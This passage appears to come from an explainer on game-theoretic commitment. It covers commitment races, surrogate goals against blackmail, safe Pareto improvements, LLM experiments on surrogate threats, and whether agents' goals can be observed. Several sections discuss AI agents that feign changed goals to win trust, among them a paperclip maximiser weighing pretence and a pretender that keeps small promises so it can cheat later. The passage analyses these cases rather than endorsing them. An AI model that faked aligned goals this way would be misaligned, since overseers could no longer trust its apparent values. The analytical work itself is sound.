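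The race is dangerous because each side may commit before learning that the other has. In an example from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's, and then neither successor can back down.

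They could try to avoid this by committing to demand 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible demand. But an AI may fear that a rival who knows it will back down will demand more, which gives the AI a reason to drop the exception. An agent that hurries to commit may also do so before it understands what it is bargaining over or with whom.

### Goals that resist blackmail

A blackmailer threatens to harm an agent unless it hands over what he wants. Suppose that if he carried out the threat, the agent would lose 100 and he would lose 20, and both think there is a 1/2 chance that he would do it. If the agent refuses, it can expect to lose 50 and the blackmailer 10.

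*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) applies Nash's formula to threats of this kind. Compared with a refusal, a payment of R leaves the agent 50 − R better off and the blackmailer 10 + R better off. The product (50 − R)(10 + R) is highest when R is 20, so the formula gives a payment of 20. In general, the payment is half the difference between the agent's expected loss and the blackmailer's expected cost.

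If the agent acquires goals that make giving in worse by more than 50, however small the payment, it would rather refuse than pay anything. A blackmailer who can see this expects to lose 10 by making the threat, so he doesn't make it, and the agent loses nothing instead of 20. The taste for revenge in the deterrence game protects an agent in much the same way.

The agent's goals protect it only if the blackmailer learns of them before he commits to the threat. If he learns of them later, the agent still refuses and can expect to lose 50. If the chance that he learns in time is q, the agent's expected loss is 50(1 − q). For this to be less than the 20 it would otherwise have paid, q must be above 60%.

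Blackmailers can change their goals too. Miller and colleagues point out that a victim will pay only if it believes that harm will follow a refusal and won't follow a payment. A blackmailer who was visibly honest about both would be more effective. In the example, if he were certain to carry out his threat, the payment would rise from 20 to 40. An agent that met him before changing its own goals would do better to pay 40 than to lose 100, so blackmail is also a commitment race.

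### Telling blackmail from trade

It is hard to specify a goal of refusing blackmail that doesn't also rule out ordinary trade. Miller and colleagues mention a barista who won't sell a café latte for less than $3.95. Like a blackmailer, she withholds something the customer wants until he pays. An agent that simply hated giving in to demands could not buy the coffee or pay an enemy to become an ally.

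One possible test for telling blackmail from trade is to compare the threatened outcome with what would have happened if the two parties had never met. When the barista refuses, the customer is no worse off than before he walked in, whereas a blackmailer's victim is. But the agent that insists on $80 counts as an honest trader under this test, because a partner that refuses gets nothing, just as it would have without the meeting. Miller and colleagues still think the $80 demand is close to blackmail, though they can't say exactly how it differs from a reasonable request for $50.

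Another test comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which describes a threatened act as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. Suppose a neighbour asks for $1,000 in return for not building a wall that would block the agent's view. This is a trade if he wants the wall for its own sake, but blackmail if he drew up the plans only to be paid for dropping them. The plans look the same in both cases, so the agent has to find out what the neighbour wants, which he has a reason to hide.

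The same difficulty affects defences against *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone threatens an enormous harm that he is almost certainly unable to inflict. For example, a stranger demands one paperclip from a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ of them if it refuses. If the maximiser thinks there is a one in 10¹² chance that he can do so, it expects to lose 1,000 paperclips on average by refusing, so it hands one over. It could protect itself by ignoring all very unlikely disasters, but it would then neglect real ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should ignore only those that someone is using for a mugging, which again requires it to recognise a threat.

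### Surrogate goals

An agent that refuses to give in to threats still suffers the full harm when someone carries one out. It could instead adopt a new goal, so that the harm falls on something it didn't originally care about. The paperclip maximiser that came to hate green paperclips did this with enemies who only wanted to hurt it. But a threatener usually wants something from the agent, so he will attack the new goal only if that is as good a way to get it as attacking the original one.

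Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, she acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. This is a *surrogate goal*, and Baumann hopes it will work as follows:

1. Bob sees that Alice now dreads the sphere at least as much as death.
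2. He threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
3. Alice responds as she would have responded to the death threat. If she would have paid, she still pays.
4. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, there is a new platinum sphere in the world, which doesn't matter at all by her original goals.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

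In the blackmail example, suppose one negotiation in ten breaks down, perhaps because the two sides misjudge each other. Without a surrogate goal, the agent loses an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23. With one, it loses only the payments, which average 18. If the blackmailer loses 10 by carrying out either the real threat or the surrogate one, he averages 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 with or without the surrogate goal. He therefore has no reason to object to it, though he would if the agent had decided never to pay.

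Alice must be disposed to pay to prevent the sphere. If she secretly regarded it as harmless, she would refuse every time, and Bob would go back to threatening her life. But, as in the promise and deterrence games, she could keep her original goals if she could bind her later choices, here by committing to treat both threats alike. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a policy *concession-equivalent*, meaning that the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against what it originally cared about.

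### Why would the threatener go along?

Bob has to believe that Alice has the new goal. If he doesn't, he threatens her life as before. She still cares about her life, so she is no worse off than if she had not changed. Baumann notes that once Alice has the goal, she has a motive to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites them to threaten the new goal. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

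The surrogate threat must also suit Bob at least as well as the real one. If making the sphere is worse for him than killing Alice, he will prefer the death threat. If the two are equally bad for him, he has no reason to prefer either and may still choose the death threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues mention one remedy, making the agent less willing to give in to real threats. But if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent will then refuse more real threats than before.

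Alternatively, the agent can choose a surrogate that costs the threatener slightly less to attack, but this raises the payment. In the blackmail example, if carrying out the surrogate threat costs the blackmailer 16 instead of 20, the payment under Nash's formula rises from 20 to 21. If it costs him only 4, the payment rises to 24. The agent would like to make the difference just large enough for the surrogate to be the more attractive target, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most cases neither side has perfect information about how attractive the two kinds of threat are. An agent that doesn't know the blackmailer's costs has to leave a margin for error, which raises the payment further.

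Baumann thinks the ideal surrogate goal makes threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will face more threats. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at what the agent cared about beforehand, since only that could have deterred the agent from adopting the new goal.

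### Keeping the original goals safe

Even if Bob threatens to make the sphere, Alice's original goals may still suffer, because he might also threaten to kill her to put as much pressure on her as he can. Baumann suggests making her aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one instead. The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice had adopted the goal of preventing murder, Bob could target both goals by threatening to kill her.

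The new goal should make no difference when nobody is threatening her. Baumann picks an object as odd as the sphere because an aversion to something common would distort her everyday choices. She could instead care about the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat. That would be neater, but she would again have to tell threats from trade.

Once she has changed, Alice also has a reason to change again. She now considers the sphere a disaster, so she might protect herself from it with a second surrogate goal, or remove the first one to stop people from threatening her with the sphere. Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks Alice could avoid the problem by also coming to care about keeping her new goals.

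If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer the death threat. The relatives could all adopt the same aversion, but they would have to coordinate on an arbitrary object, and someone who adopted a different aversion might escape some of the threats.

### Tests with language models

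Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the other, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the first.

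Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal did not work well. Further training on example responses worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version. It doesn't see the original while responding, because a model that knew the threat was only to burn money might be less inclined to give in.

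The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to test whether the models would now make an extra effort to prevent it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

The models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were much weaker than today's. The researchers had to word the basic instructions carefully, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. More importantly, no threatener in the experiment had to choose which threat to make. The results are therefore evidence that a target can respond in the right way, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would switch to threatening the surrogate. The three-step procedure implements a concession-equivalent policy without changing the model's goals.

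### Safe Pareto improvements

When both sides may come to blows, both can take similar precautions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send the army to demand the desert or keep it at home for defence:

| | Country B demands | Country B refrains |
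|---|---|---|
| Country A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both countries tell their commissions to raise no army and to choose only whether to send their leader to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each country also has its commission treat this outcome as worth −3, perhaps by setting the members' pay accordingly. The other outcomes are worth the same as before.

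The commissions now face the table above with leaders in place of armies, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In one equilibrium, each commission makes a demand with probability 1/4, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves everyone at least as well off. This one is *safe* because it holds however likely the commissions are to clash, so the countries don't have to estimate that probability or agree on a fair division of the desert. It assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 when the other's army arrived.

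*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in which the parties hold a lottery for the territory instead of going to war. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals the chance it would have had of winning the war.

### Cheaper conflicts and harder demands

A safe improvement holds the parties' way of bargaining fixed, but they may bargain harder if they know that a clash will do less harm. Suppose that tough agents in the $100 game find a way to get $20 each when they meet, instead of nothing. For any two agents whose goals are already settled, this is a safe improvement. But an agent choosing its goals now gets $20 against a tough partner whether it is tough or ordinary, and against an ordinary partner it still gets $80 if it is tough and only $50 if it is ordinary. So agents become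 tough until all of them are, and their average payoff falls from $32 to $20.

If a clash pays each agent $10, the share of tough agents rises from 60% to 75%, and the average payoff falls to $27.50. Agents are better off than before only if a clash pays each more than $32.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to join such arrangements only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It discusses two ways to define this condition precisely. An agent's demands are *participation-independent* if they would be the same had its partner not joined. They are *foreknowledge-independent* if they would be the same had the agent known in advance that its partner would not join. An agent that demands $80 from everyone is participation-independent. But it isn't foreknowledge-independent if it would have demanded only $50 had it expected clashes to be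 as costly as before. This difference can matter a lot, as the $100 game shows.

An agent has a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain. If it already dreads the platinum sphere, it will weigh the risk of a clash as seriously as it used to weigh the risk of death. But if it sets its demands first, knowing it will soon have a surrogate goal, it has little to fear from setting them too high.

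### Would each side choose to take part?

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when each party would want to take part, given its own expectations about the others. In their example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot, on the chance that the other will yield.

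Each person can add a clause telling their assistant's program to take the third slot if the other program has a matching clause and their demands clash. That slot gives each person 1, the same as yielding completely, so offering it gives the other person no more than they would get by yielding. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player never expects to lose by being willing to fall back on an outcome of this kind. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a program merely for containing such a clause. Such clauses also partly solve another problem, which is that the parties may each insist on a different safe improvement and end up bargaining over which one to use.

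The proof takes each player's expectations about the others as given, so it doesn't rule out the effect on demands in the $100 game. In that game too, every tough agent prefers $20 to nothing when it meets another tough agent, whatever share of agents is tough. The average falls because being tough has become less risky for everyone.

The players in this model can also check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could make this check unnecessary. If an agent had a surrogate goal and full control of the bargaining, the other side might only need to verify that the agent has that goal.

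Oesterheld makes the more basic objection that a safe improvement is better only than some default way of bargaining. In the blackmail example, a surrogate goal reduces the agent's average loss from 23 to 18. But a visible aversion to giving in would reduce the loss to 0 if the blackmailer learned of it in time, so beating the default doesn't show that the surrogate goal is the better choice. Baumann suggests that an agent could adopt the surrogate goal first and then the aversion, so that any threateners who punished it for refusing to pay would do so by making platinum spheres.

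## What happens when goals are hidden, imitated or misread?

An agent that changes its goals to influence others depends on them to notice the change. In the deterrence game, a taste for revenge raises the agent's payoff from 4 to 10 if the challenger notices it, but lowers the payoff to 1 otherwise.

### How likely must others be to notice?

Suppose the challenger notices the taste for revenge with probability q.

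1. By its original goals, the agent can expect 10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q if it changes.
2. It can expect 4 if it doesn't.
3. The change is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 1/3.

The same calculation works for any change of goals. If the agent gains G when others notice the change and loses L when they don't, it breaks even when the probability of being noticed is L/(L + G), which here is 3/(3 + 6), or 1/3. In the promise game, L is 0, so any chance above zero of being noticed makes the change worthwhile.

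Small changes of goals can have a very low break-even probability. The two firms that compete on quantity earn 900 each when both managers maximise profit. Suppose owner 1 gives his manager an imaginary discount of s dollars per unit, and owner 2 gives none. If manager 2 notices, he cuts his output, and firm 1's profit rises by 10s − 2s²/9. If he doesn't notice, he keeps making 30 units, and firm 1's profit falls by s²/4.

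With a discount of $1, firm 1 gains 9.78 if manager 2 notices and loses 0.25 otherwise, so it breaks even if the probability of notice is about 2.5%. With a discount of $22.50, which is best if manager 2 is certain to notice, it gains 112.50 or loses 126.56, and the break-even probability is about 53%. If manager 2 notices with probability p, the best discount is 180p/(9 − p), or about $2 when p is 10%. So an owner who expects rivals to learn little about his manager's contract should still distort it, but only slightly.

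### Can a little noise destroy a commitment?

These calculations assume that others believe whatever they see. An observer who knows that appearances can mislead will also consider which goals the agent probably adopted. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this reasoning can eliminate the whole benefit of moving first, even if the observer is rarely wrong.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a game much like Bagwell's own example. A leader chooses S or C. A follower receives a signal of his choice and then chooses S or C herself. The payoffs, in German marks with the leader's first, are:

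| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If her choice is fixed, he gets 1.60 more from C than from S. But if she can see his choice, she will match it, so he gets 4.80 from S and only 3.20 from C. He therefore commits to S.

Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time.

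1. If the follower is certain that the leader chose S, she will choose S even when the signal says C, because she will put the signal down to error.
2. The leader could then choose C and get 6.40, so her certainty would be misplaced.
3. If she is certain that he chose C, she will choose C whatever the signal says, and his best reply is indeed C.

The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore for both to choose C, exactly as if the follower could see nothing.

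van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players do randomise. In Huck and Müller's game, there is one in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to come from an error as from a leader who really chose C, which leaves the follower indifferent between her two options. She answers that signal with S about 49% of the time, and the leader averages 4.78. With an error rate of 10%, he still averages 4.60. As the noise shrinks, the result approaches the 4.80 he would get if she saw his choice perfectly. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found something similar for larger numbers of players. Except in games with special payoffs, small noise leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes approximately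 intact.

Bagwell's argument also applies to the promise game. A partner who was certain that the agent would feel guilt would trust it even if it appeared not to, and the agent would then do better without guilt, getting 8 instead of 5. But if the partner misreads the agent 10% of the time, there is again an equilibrium close to full trust. The agent acquires guilt with probability 90%, the partner trusts every agent that looks conscientious and about 55% of those that don't, and the agent's average payoff is 4.78. This kind of equilibrium exists as long as the partner's error rate is below 5/13, or about 38%.

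Huck and Müller tested the two views on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played the game for five rounds, each time with a new opponent. In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders chose S when the follower could see their choice perfectly, 13 of 20 when the signal was wrong 1% of the time, and 7 of 20 when it was wrong 10% of the time. By the fifth round, 19 leaders chose S at the 1% error rate and 14 at the 10% rate. In a further session with a 10% error rate and ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders were choosing S at the end.

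Followers mostly took the signal at face value. In the noisy games, they saw an S signal 212 times and answered it with C only 16 times. Leaders learned that they could rely on this. So noise seems to cost people little of the benefit of commitment once they have some experience, though it did put many leaders off at first. (With perfect signals, the number of leaders choosing S fell slightly in the later rounds, apparently because some of them were bored.)

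Making the leader's choice costly to observe can undermine commitment just as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* considers followers who must pay a small amount to see the leader's choice. A follower who is sure what she will see has no reason to pay, but if she doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep to S. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the choice were invisible. As with noise, this conclusion weakens if players are less than fully rational. But in Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the second player in a contest can pay for a more precise signal, and an equilibrium with randomised choices preserves the full value of commitment.

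### Why not just pretend?

In Huck and Müller's experiment, the leaders had no way to tamper with the signal. Agents with goals to hide often do. As Miller and colleagues point out, an agent that could falsely convince others of a change would do better than one that really changed, because it would get the same treatment without later having to act on goals it doesn't share. The two earlier games give these payoffs by the agent's original goals:

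| | Others believe it | Others don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Really acquires guilt | 5 | 0 |
| Pretends to have guilt | 8 | 0 |
| Really acquires a taste for revenge | 10 | 1 |
| Pretends to have a taste for revenge | 10 | 4 |

An agent that fakes a goal does at least as well in every column as one that really has it. It gains more by faking guilt when the pretense works. If it fakes vengefulness and the pretense fails, it loses less because it can still yield.

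A real change is therefore better only if it is more convincing. Suppose others believe a real change with probability p and a pretence with probability q. Acquiring guilt is worth 5p and pretending is worth 8q, so acquiring it is better only if pretending succeeds less than 5/8 as often. A real taste for revenge is worth 1 + 9p and bluffing is worth 4 + 6q. If bluffing works half the time, the real taste is better only if it convinces more than 2/3 of challengers, compared with 1/3 if bluffing never works.

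Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story in which a paperclip maximiser considers pretending to care about people. It decides to change its goals instead, because at its present level of intelligence it would probably get caught pretending. A more capable machine facing the same people might decide to pretend, so its intelligence may be a reason to doubt that its goals have changed, even if they appear to have.

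If pretending to feel guilt always worked, no agent would have a reason to acquire real guilt. Partners who understood this would trust nobody, not even an agent that really had acquired it. That agent could not prove itself by making a sacrifice in advance. Being trusted is worth only 5 to it but 8 to a pretender, so a pretender would match any sacrifice the honest agent was willing to make.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks its promise doesn't distinguish the two either. If the deposit is less than 3, the pretender will still pay it, break the promise and gain overall. If it is more than 3, even an agent without guilt will keep its promise, so nobody needs to know its goals.

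### Making a change believable

That leaves evidence about the goals themselves. Miller and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could show others its code. Agents that wanted to keep the rest of their design private could agree to let a program read each one's code and report only its goals.

An agent could also rewrite itself so that its goals are easier to read. The machine in Miller and colleagues' story does this when its programmers worry that it may be biding its time. It simplifies the code that determines its goals without changing the goals themselves. Easily verified goals are worth more to an agent that wants trust, so Miller and colleagues expect many artificial agents to come to have them. In terms of the model, an agent should choose V partly for how well it can prove that it has V. It may do better with a crude goal that others can check than with a subtler one that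 would serve U better if others could check it too.

An observer can also infer a good deal about an agent's goals from which options it takes and which it gives up. An agent can hide its goals by sometimes acting against them, but each time it gives up some of what it wants, and it could hide them entirely only by acting at random. Miller and colleagues add that an agent spread over light-years would find it hard to keep up a coordinated pretence. A machine that expected to meet its equals one day might even treat life on Earth well because they would judge it by that treatment.

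This kind of evidence can mislead, because a pretender can gain by imitating an honest agent while the stakes are small. In the promise game, keeping a promise means giving up 3. Suppose a pretender expects that after 20 kept promises, its partner will trust it with something worth 80 to a cheat. It gives up 60 by keeping the promises and gains 80 by cheating, so it ends up 20 ahead. Twenty kept promises are then good evidence about how an agent handles small temptations but poor evidence about how it handles a large one. They might be better evidence if the pretender did not know when, or whether, the large one would come.

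An agent's ability to change its goals also makes its past behaviour a weaker guide to its current goals. Miller and colleagues think others could partly make up for this by predicting the change. Those others know that the agent would change its goals to influence them, so they can ask which goals would influence them best.

Even a complete and honest inspection shows only what the agent wants now. As with merged goals, a hidden virus could later restore the agent's old goals, even if the agent is sincere. In the story, the machine doesn't remember planting a virus, but it recognises that its earlier self might have falsified its memory. It uses a lot of computing power to search for one and considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify this.

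Others may fear the same thing. In the promise game, a partner who thinks the agent's guilt will vanish with probability b before the promise is due expects 5(1 − b) − 5b = 5 − 10b from trusting it. The partner will trust only if b is below 1/2. If the partner lost 45 instead of 5 when betrayed, b would have to be below 1/10. A real change can thus bring the agent no benefit because the partner thinks it might be reversed, even if the agent doesn't intend to reverse it.

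### How much checking is worthwhile?

Checking on others takes effort and is worthwhile only if there are enough cheats. Frank, who asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience, treated this as a question about whole populations. To illustrate his argument, suppose that two honest people who deal with each other get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. When an honest person deals with a cheat, the honest person gets 0 and the cheat gets 6. An honest person can give up 1 to find out what potential partners are like and deal only with an honest one.

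1. An honest person who checks gets 4 − 1 = 3.
2. If a share h of people are honest, one who deals with whoever comes along averages 4h.
3. Checking therefore pays only if h is below 3/4.

Suppose that whichever kind of person does better becomes more common. When more than 75% are honest, nobody checks. A cheat then gets 2 more than an honest person would from the same partner, so cheats multiply. When fewer than 75% are honest, the honest people check and get 3. The cheats, who can deal only with each other, get 2, so honesty spreads. The population settles at about 75% honest, with both kinds averaging 3. (This is slightly too simple, because the cheats whom careful people turn away go on to meet careless ones. An unchecked partner is therefore more likely to be a cheat than h suggests.)

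If checking lowers a person's payoff by c, the break-even share of honest people is 1 − c/4 and everyone's average payoff is 4 − c. When c is 0.1, the population is 97.5% honest. When c is above 2, honest people who check do worse than cheats who deal with each other, and honesty dies out. Cheats disappear completely only if c is zero, because nobody would accept a lower payoff to check if everyone were honest. *The Fragility of Commitment* found the same difficulty with leaders and followers.

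A conscience survives in this population but gives no advantage. A newcomer who could choose whether to have one would average 3 either way. The example also holds the skill of cheats fixed. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an argument Frank made in 1988, that natural selection will favor greater investment in scrutiny when cheats do more harm. By the same reasoning, it will favor greater investment in deception when cheats gain more, and either side may get ahead.

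### Can people tell who will cooperate?

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict what a stranger will do in a prisoner's dilemma. They put 99 people in groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The participants knew they would then play the game once with each of the others, and they could make promises, though nothing enforced them. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector got $3 and the other player nothing. Each participant predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

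If two-thirds of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right two-thirds of the time without being able to tell cooperators from defectors, so accuracy above 50% isn't necessarily better than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) avoids this problem by using the odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who goes on to cooperate, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. Random guessing gives an odds ratio of 1.

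Sparks and colleagues ran three new experiments of this kind. The first had an odds ratio of 0.90, so it gave no sign that people could tell cooperators from defectors. The other two had ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. When they combined these results with those of Frank's team and two other groups, the overall ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. They left out anyone who had openly promised to defect, since such people were easy to predict. In the experiment with the ratio of 4.00, players' choices became public afterwards, so the encounter was not quite a one-off. Without that experiment, the overall ratio was 1.99.

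People seem to be worse at predicting each other's choices when they don't know that a game is coming. In Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes before learning that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 66% of the time, but they could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Four gestures that earlier work had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing one's arms and leaning back, did not predict who would defect either.

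Manson and colleagues point out that when people discuss a game in advance, their task is partly to spot lies. Someone who can tell that a promise is false hasn't necessarily learned anything about the speaker's goals in general. In the researchers' own experiment, the students' choices also depended on whom they were facing. For example, students cooperated more with partners whom others rated as attractive, so to that extent they had no fixed disposition that a partner could detect.

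An odds ratio of 2.19 is probably too low to make a conscience worth acquiring. At that ratio, if people expect 80% of cooperators to cooperate, they also expect about 65% of defectors to cooperate. If partners in the promise game judged guilt equally well, an agent with guilt would average 0.80 × 5 = 4, and an agent without it would average 0.65 × 8 = 5.2. At this ratio, guilt becomes worthwhile only if partners are so wary that they trust fewer than half of the agents with guilt and an even smaller proportion of those without it.

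Longer acquaintance might change this, though the evidence is limited. One earlier experiment that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed included a few pairs who already knew each other, and all of their predictions were correct. In the team's own first experiment, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, which was no better than chance.

### When selection chooses the goals

So far the agent has chosen its goals for their effects. Goals can also spread without anyone choosing them, if people who have them do better and leave more descendants or imitators. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. People act on their own goals, but how many successors they leave depends on their *material payoff*, such as food or money. Material payoff takes the place of U in the model, even though the people may care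 about something else.

When nobody can observe anyone's goals and people meet at random, others respond to everyone in the same way. The two-line proof then shows that nobody can get a higher material payoff than someone who cares only about material payoff and chooses well. In 2001, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that the stable patterns of behaviour in such a population are equilibria of the game with material payoffs, whatever the people in it want. In the same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that purely self-interested goals are stable in a wide range of such settings, as long as people meet in groups that are small compared with the whole population.

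The taste for revenge shows why a goal can die out even when it benefits everyone who has it. Suppose challengers can't tell which agents are vengeful, and a share v of them are. A challenger who enters expects 4(1 − v) − 3v = 4 − 7v, so challengers stay out if v is above 4/7. They then leave the peaceful agents alone too, and every agent gets 10. If a few challengers enter by mistake, the vengeful agents fight and get 1, while the peaceful ones yield and get 4, so the vengeful share slowly falls. Once it drops below 4/7, all challengers enter, and the taste for revenge dies out.

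### When others can sometimes see the goals

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if everyone can see everyone else's goals, an outcome that is stable under selection must be efficient, meaning that it gives people the highest average material payoff the game allows. They also studied populations in which people see a partner's goals only some of the time.

Suppose two agents play the one-off prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent with the conditional goals V is willing to cooperate only with others that have V. Each player recognises the other's goals with probability p and otherwise learns nothing.

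1. When V-agents are rare, each defects unless it recognises another one. Two of them who meet average 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².
2. This is more than the 1 that selfish agents get from each other, for any p above 0. Against selfish agents, V-agents also get 1, so V spreads.
3. When nearly everyone has V, agents cooperate unless they recognise a selfish partner. A selfish newcomer therefore averages 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p.
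4. This is less than the 3 that V-agents get from each other only if p is above 1/2.

So a slight chance of recognition is enough for conditional cooperators to start spreading among selfish agents, but they need to recognise selfish partners more than half the time to stop selfish agents from spreading among them. When p is between 0 and 1/2, neither population is stable. This fits a finding by Dekel and his co-authors that some inefficient outcomes are stable when goals are invisible but become unstable when goals are even slightly observable.

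The example assumes that recognition is never mistaken. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how newcomers with a "secret handshake" could recognise and cooperate with one another while treating everyone else as the rest of the population did. But a selfish agent that learned the handshake would get 5 from each of them, and such imitators would spread until the handshake was no longer worth trusting. Manson and colleagues describe a similar problem for emotional displays that are supposed to be hard to fake. If defectors can signal only by sacrificing a lot, selection favours any mutation that reduces the sacrifice. They think a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptics could still produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

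Also in 2007, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed a more general result for visible goals. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals away from material payoff, some amount of distortion increases that player's material payoff. Selection therefore won't produce a population that cares only about material payoff. In the example of firms competing on quantity, a small distortion near the profit-maximising output directly reduces a firm's profit very little, while the rival's response brings a gain roughly proportional to the distortion. For a $1 discount, the loss was 0.25 and the gain 9.78. The goals that spread can be unkind, as they were for these firms' aggressive managers.

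### When like meets like

Goals that nobody can see may still survive if people tend to meet others who share them. Relatives often have similar goals, and so do neighbours who grew up with the same customs. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which goals would be stable under these conditions.

Suppose that a newcomer with unusual goals meets another of its own kind with probability σ and otherwise meets an ordinary member of the population. In the same prisoner's dilemma:

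1. A rare cooperator among defectors averages 3σ, and the defectors get 1. Cooperation can therefore spread if σ is above 1/3.
2. A rare defector among cooperators averages σ + 5(1 − σ) = 5 − 4σ, and the cooperators get 3. Cooperation can therefore resist defection if σ is above 1/2.

Alger and Weibull showed that selection favours goals that give a weight of 1 − κ to one's own material payoff and a weight of κ to the payoff one would get if the partner did the same thing. They call someone with these goals *homo moralis*, because the second part resembles asking what would happen if everyone acted this way. Someone with κ above 1/3 prefers cooperating when the partner defects, since 3κ is then more than 1. Someone with κ above 1/2 also prefers cooperating when the partner cooperates, since 3 is then more than 5 − 4κ. These are the same thresholds as for σ, and in general the stable value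 of κ equals σ. If people meet entirely at random, σ is 0 and purely selfish goals are stable, as in the earlier results.

These goals succeed even though nobody responds to them. V-agents get better treatment because whatever gave them their goals, such as a shared family or upbringing, also gave them partners with the same goals. The gum and the gene had a similar relationship. A selfish agent that became partly moral would gain no more than a carrier who gave up gum, because it would face the same partners as before unless the change affected whom it met. If those partners cooperated, it would get 3 instead of 5, though its descendants might gain if they inherited its new goals and met others like themselves.

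## Is it rational to act on goals that it was rational to adopt?

In the promise game, an agent gains by acquiring guilt because its partner then trusts it. But when the promise falls due, keeping it is worth 5 by the agent's original goals, while breaking it is worth 8. It made sense to acquire the guilt, but philosophers disagree about whether it also makes sense to act on it. Many of their arguments rely on a story about a man stranded in a desert.

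### Parfit's hitchhiker

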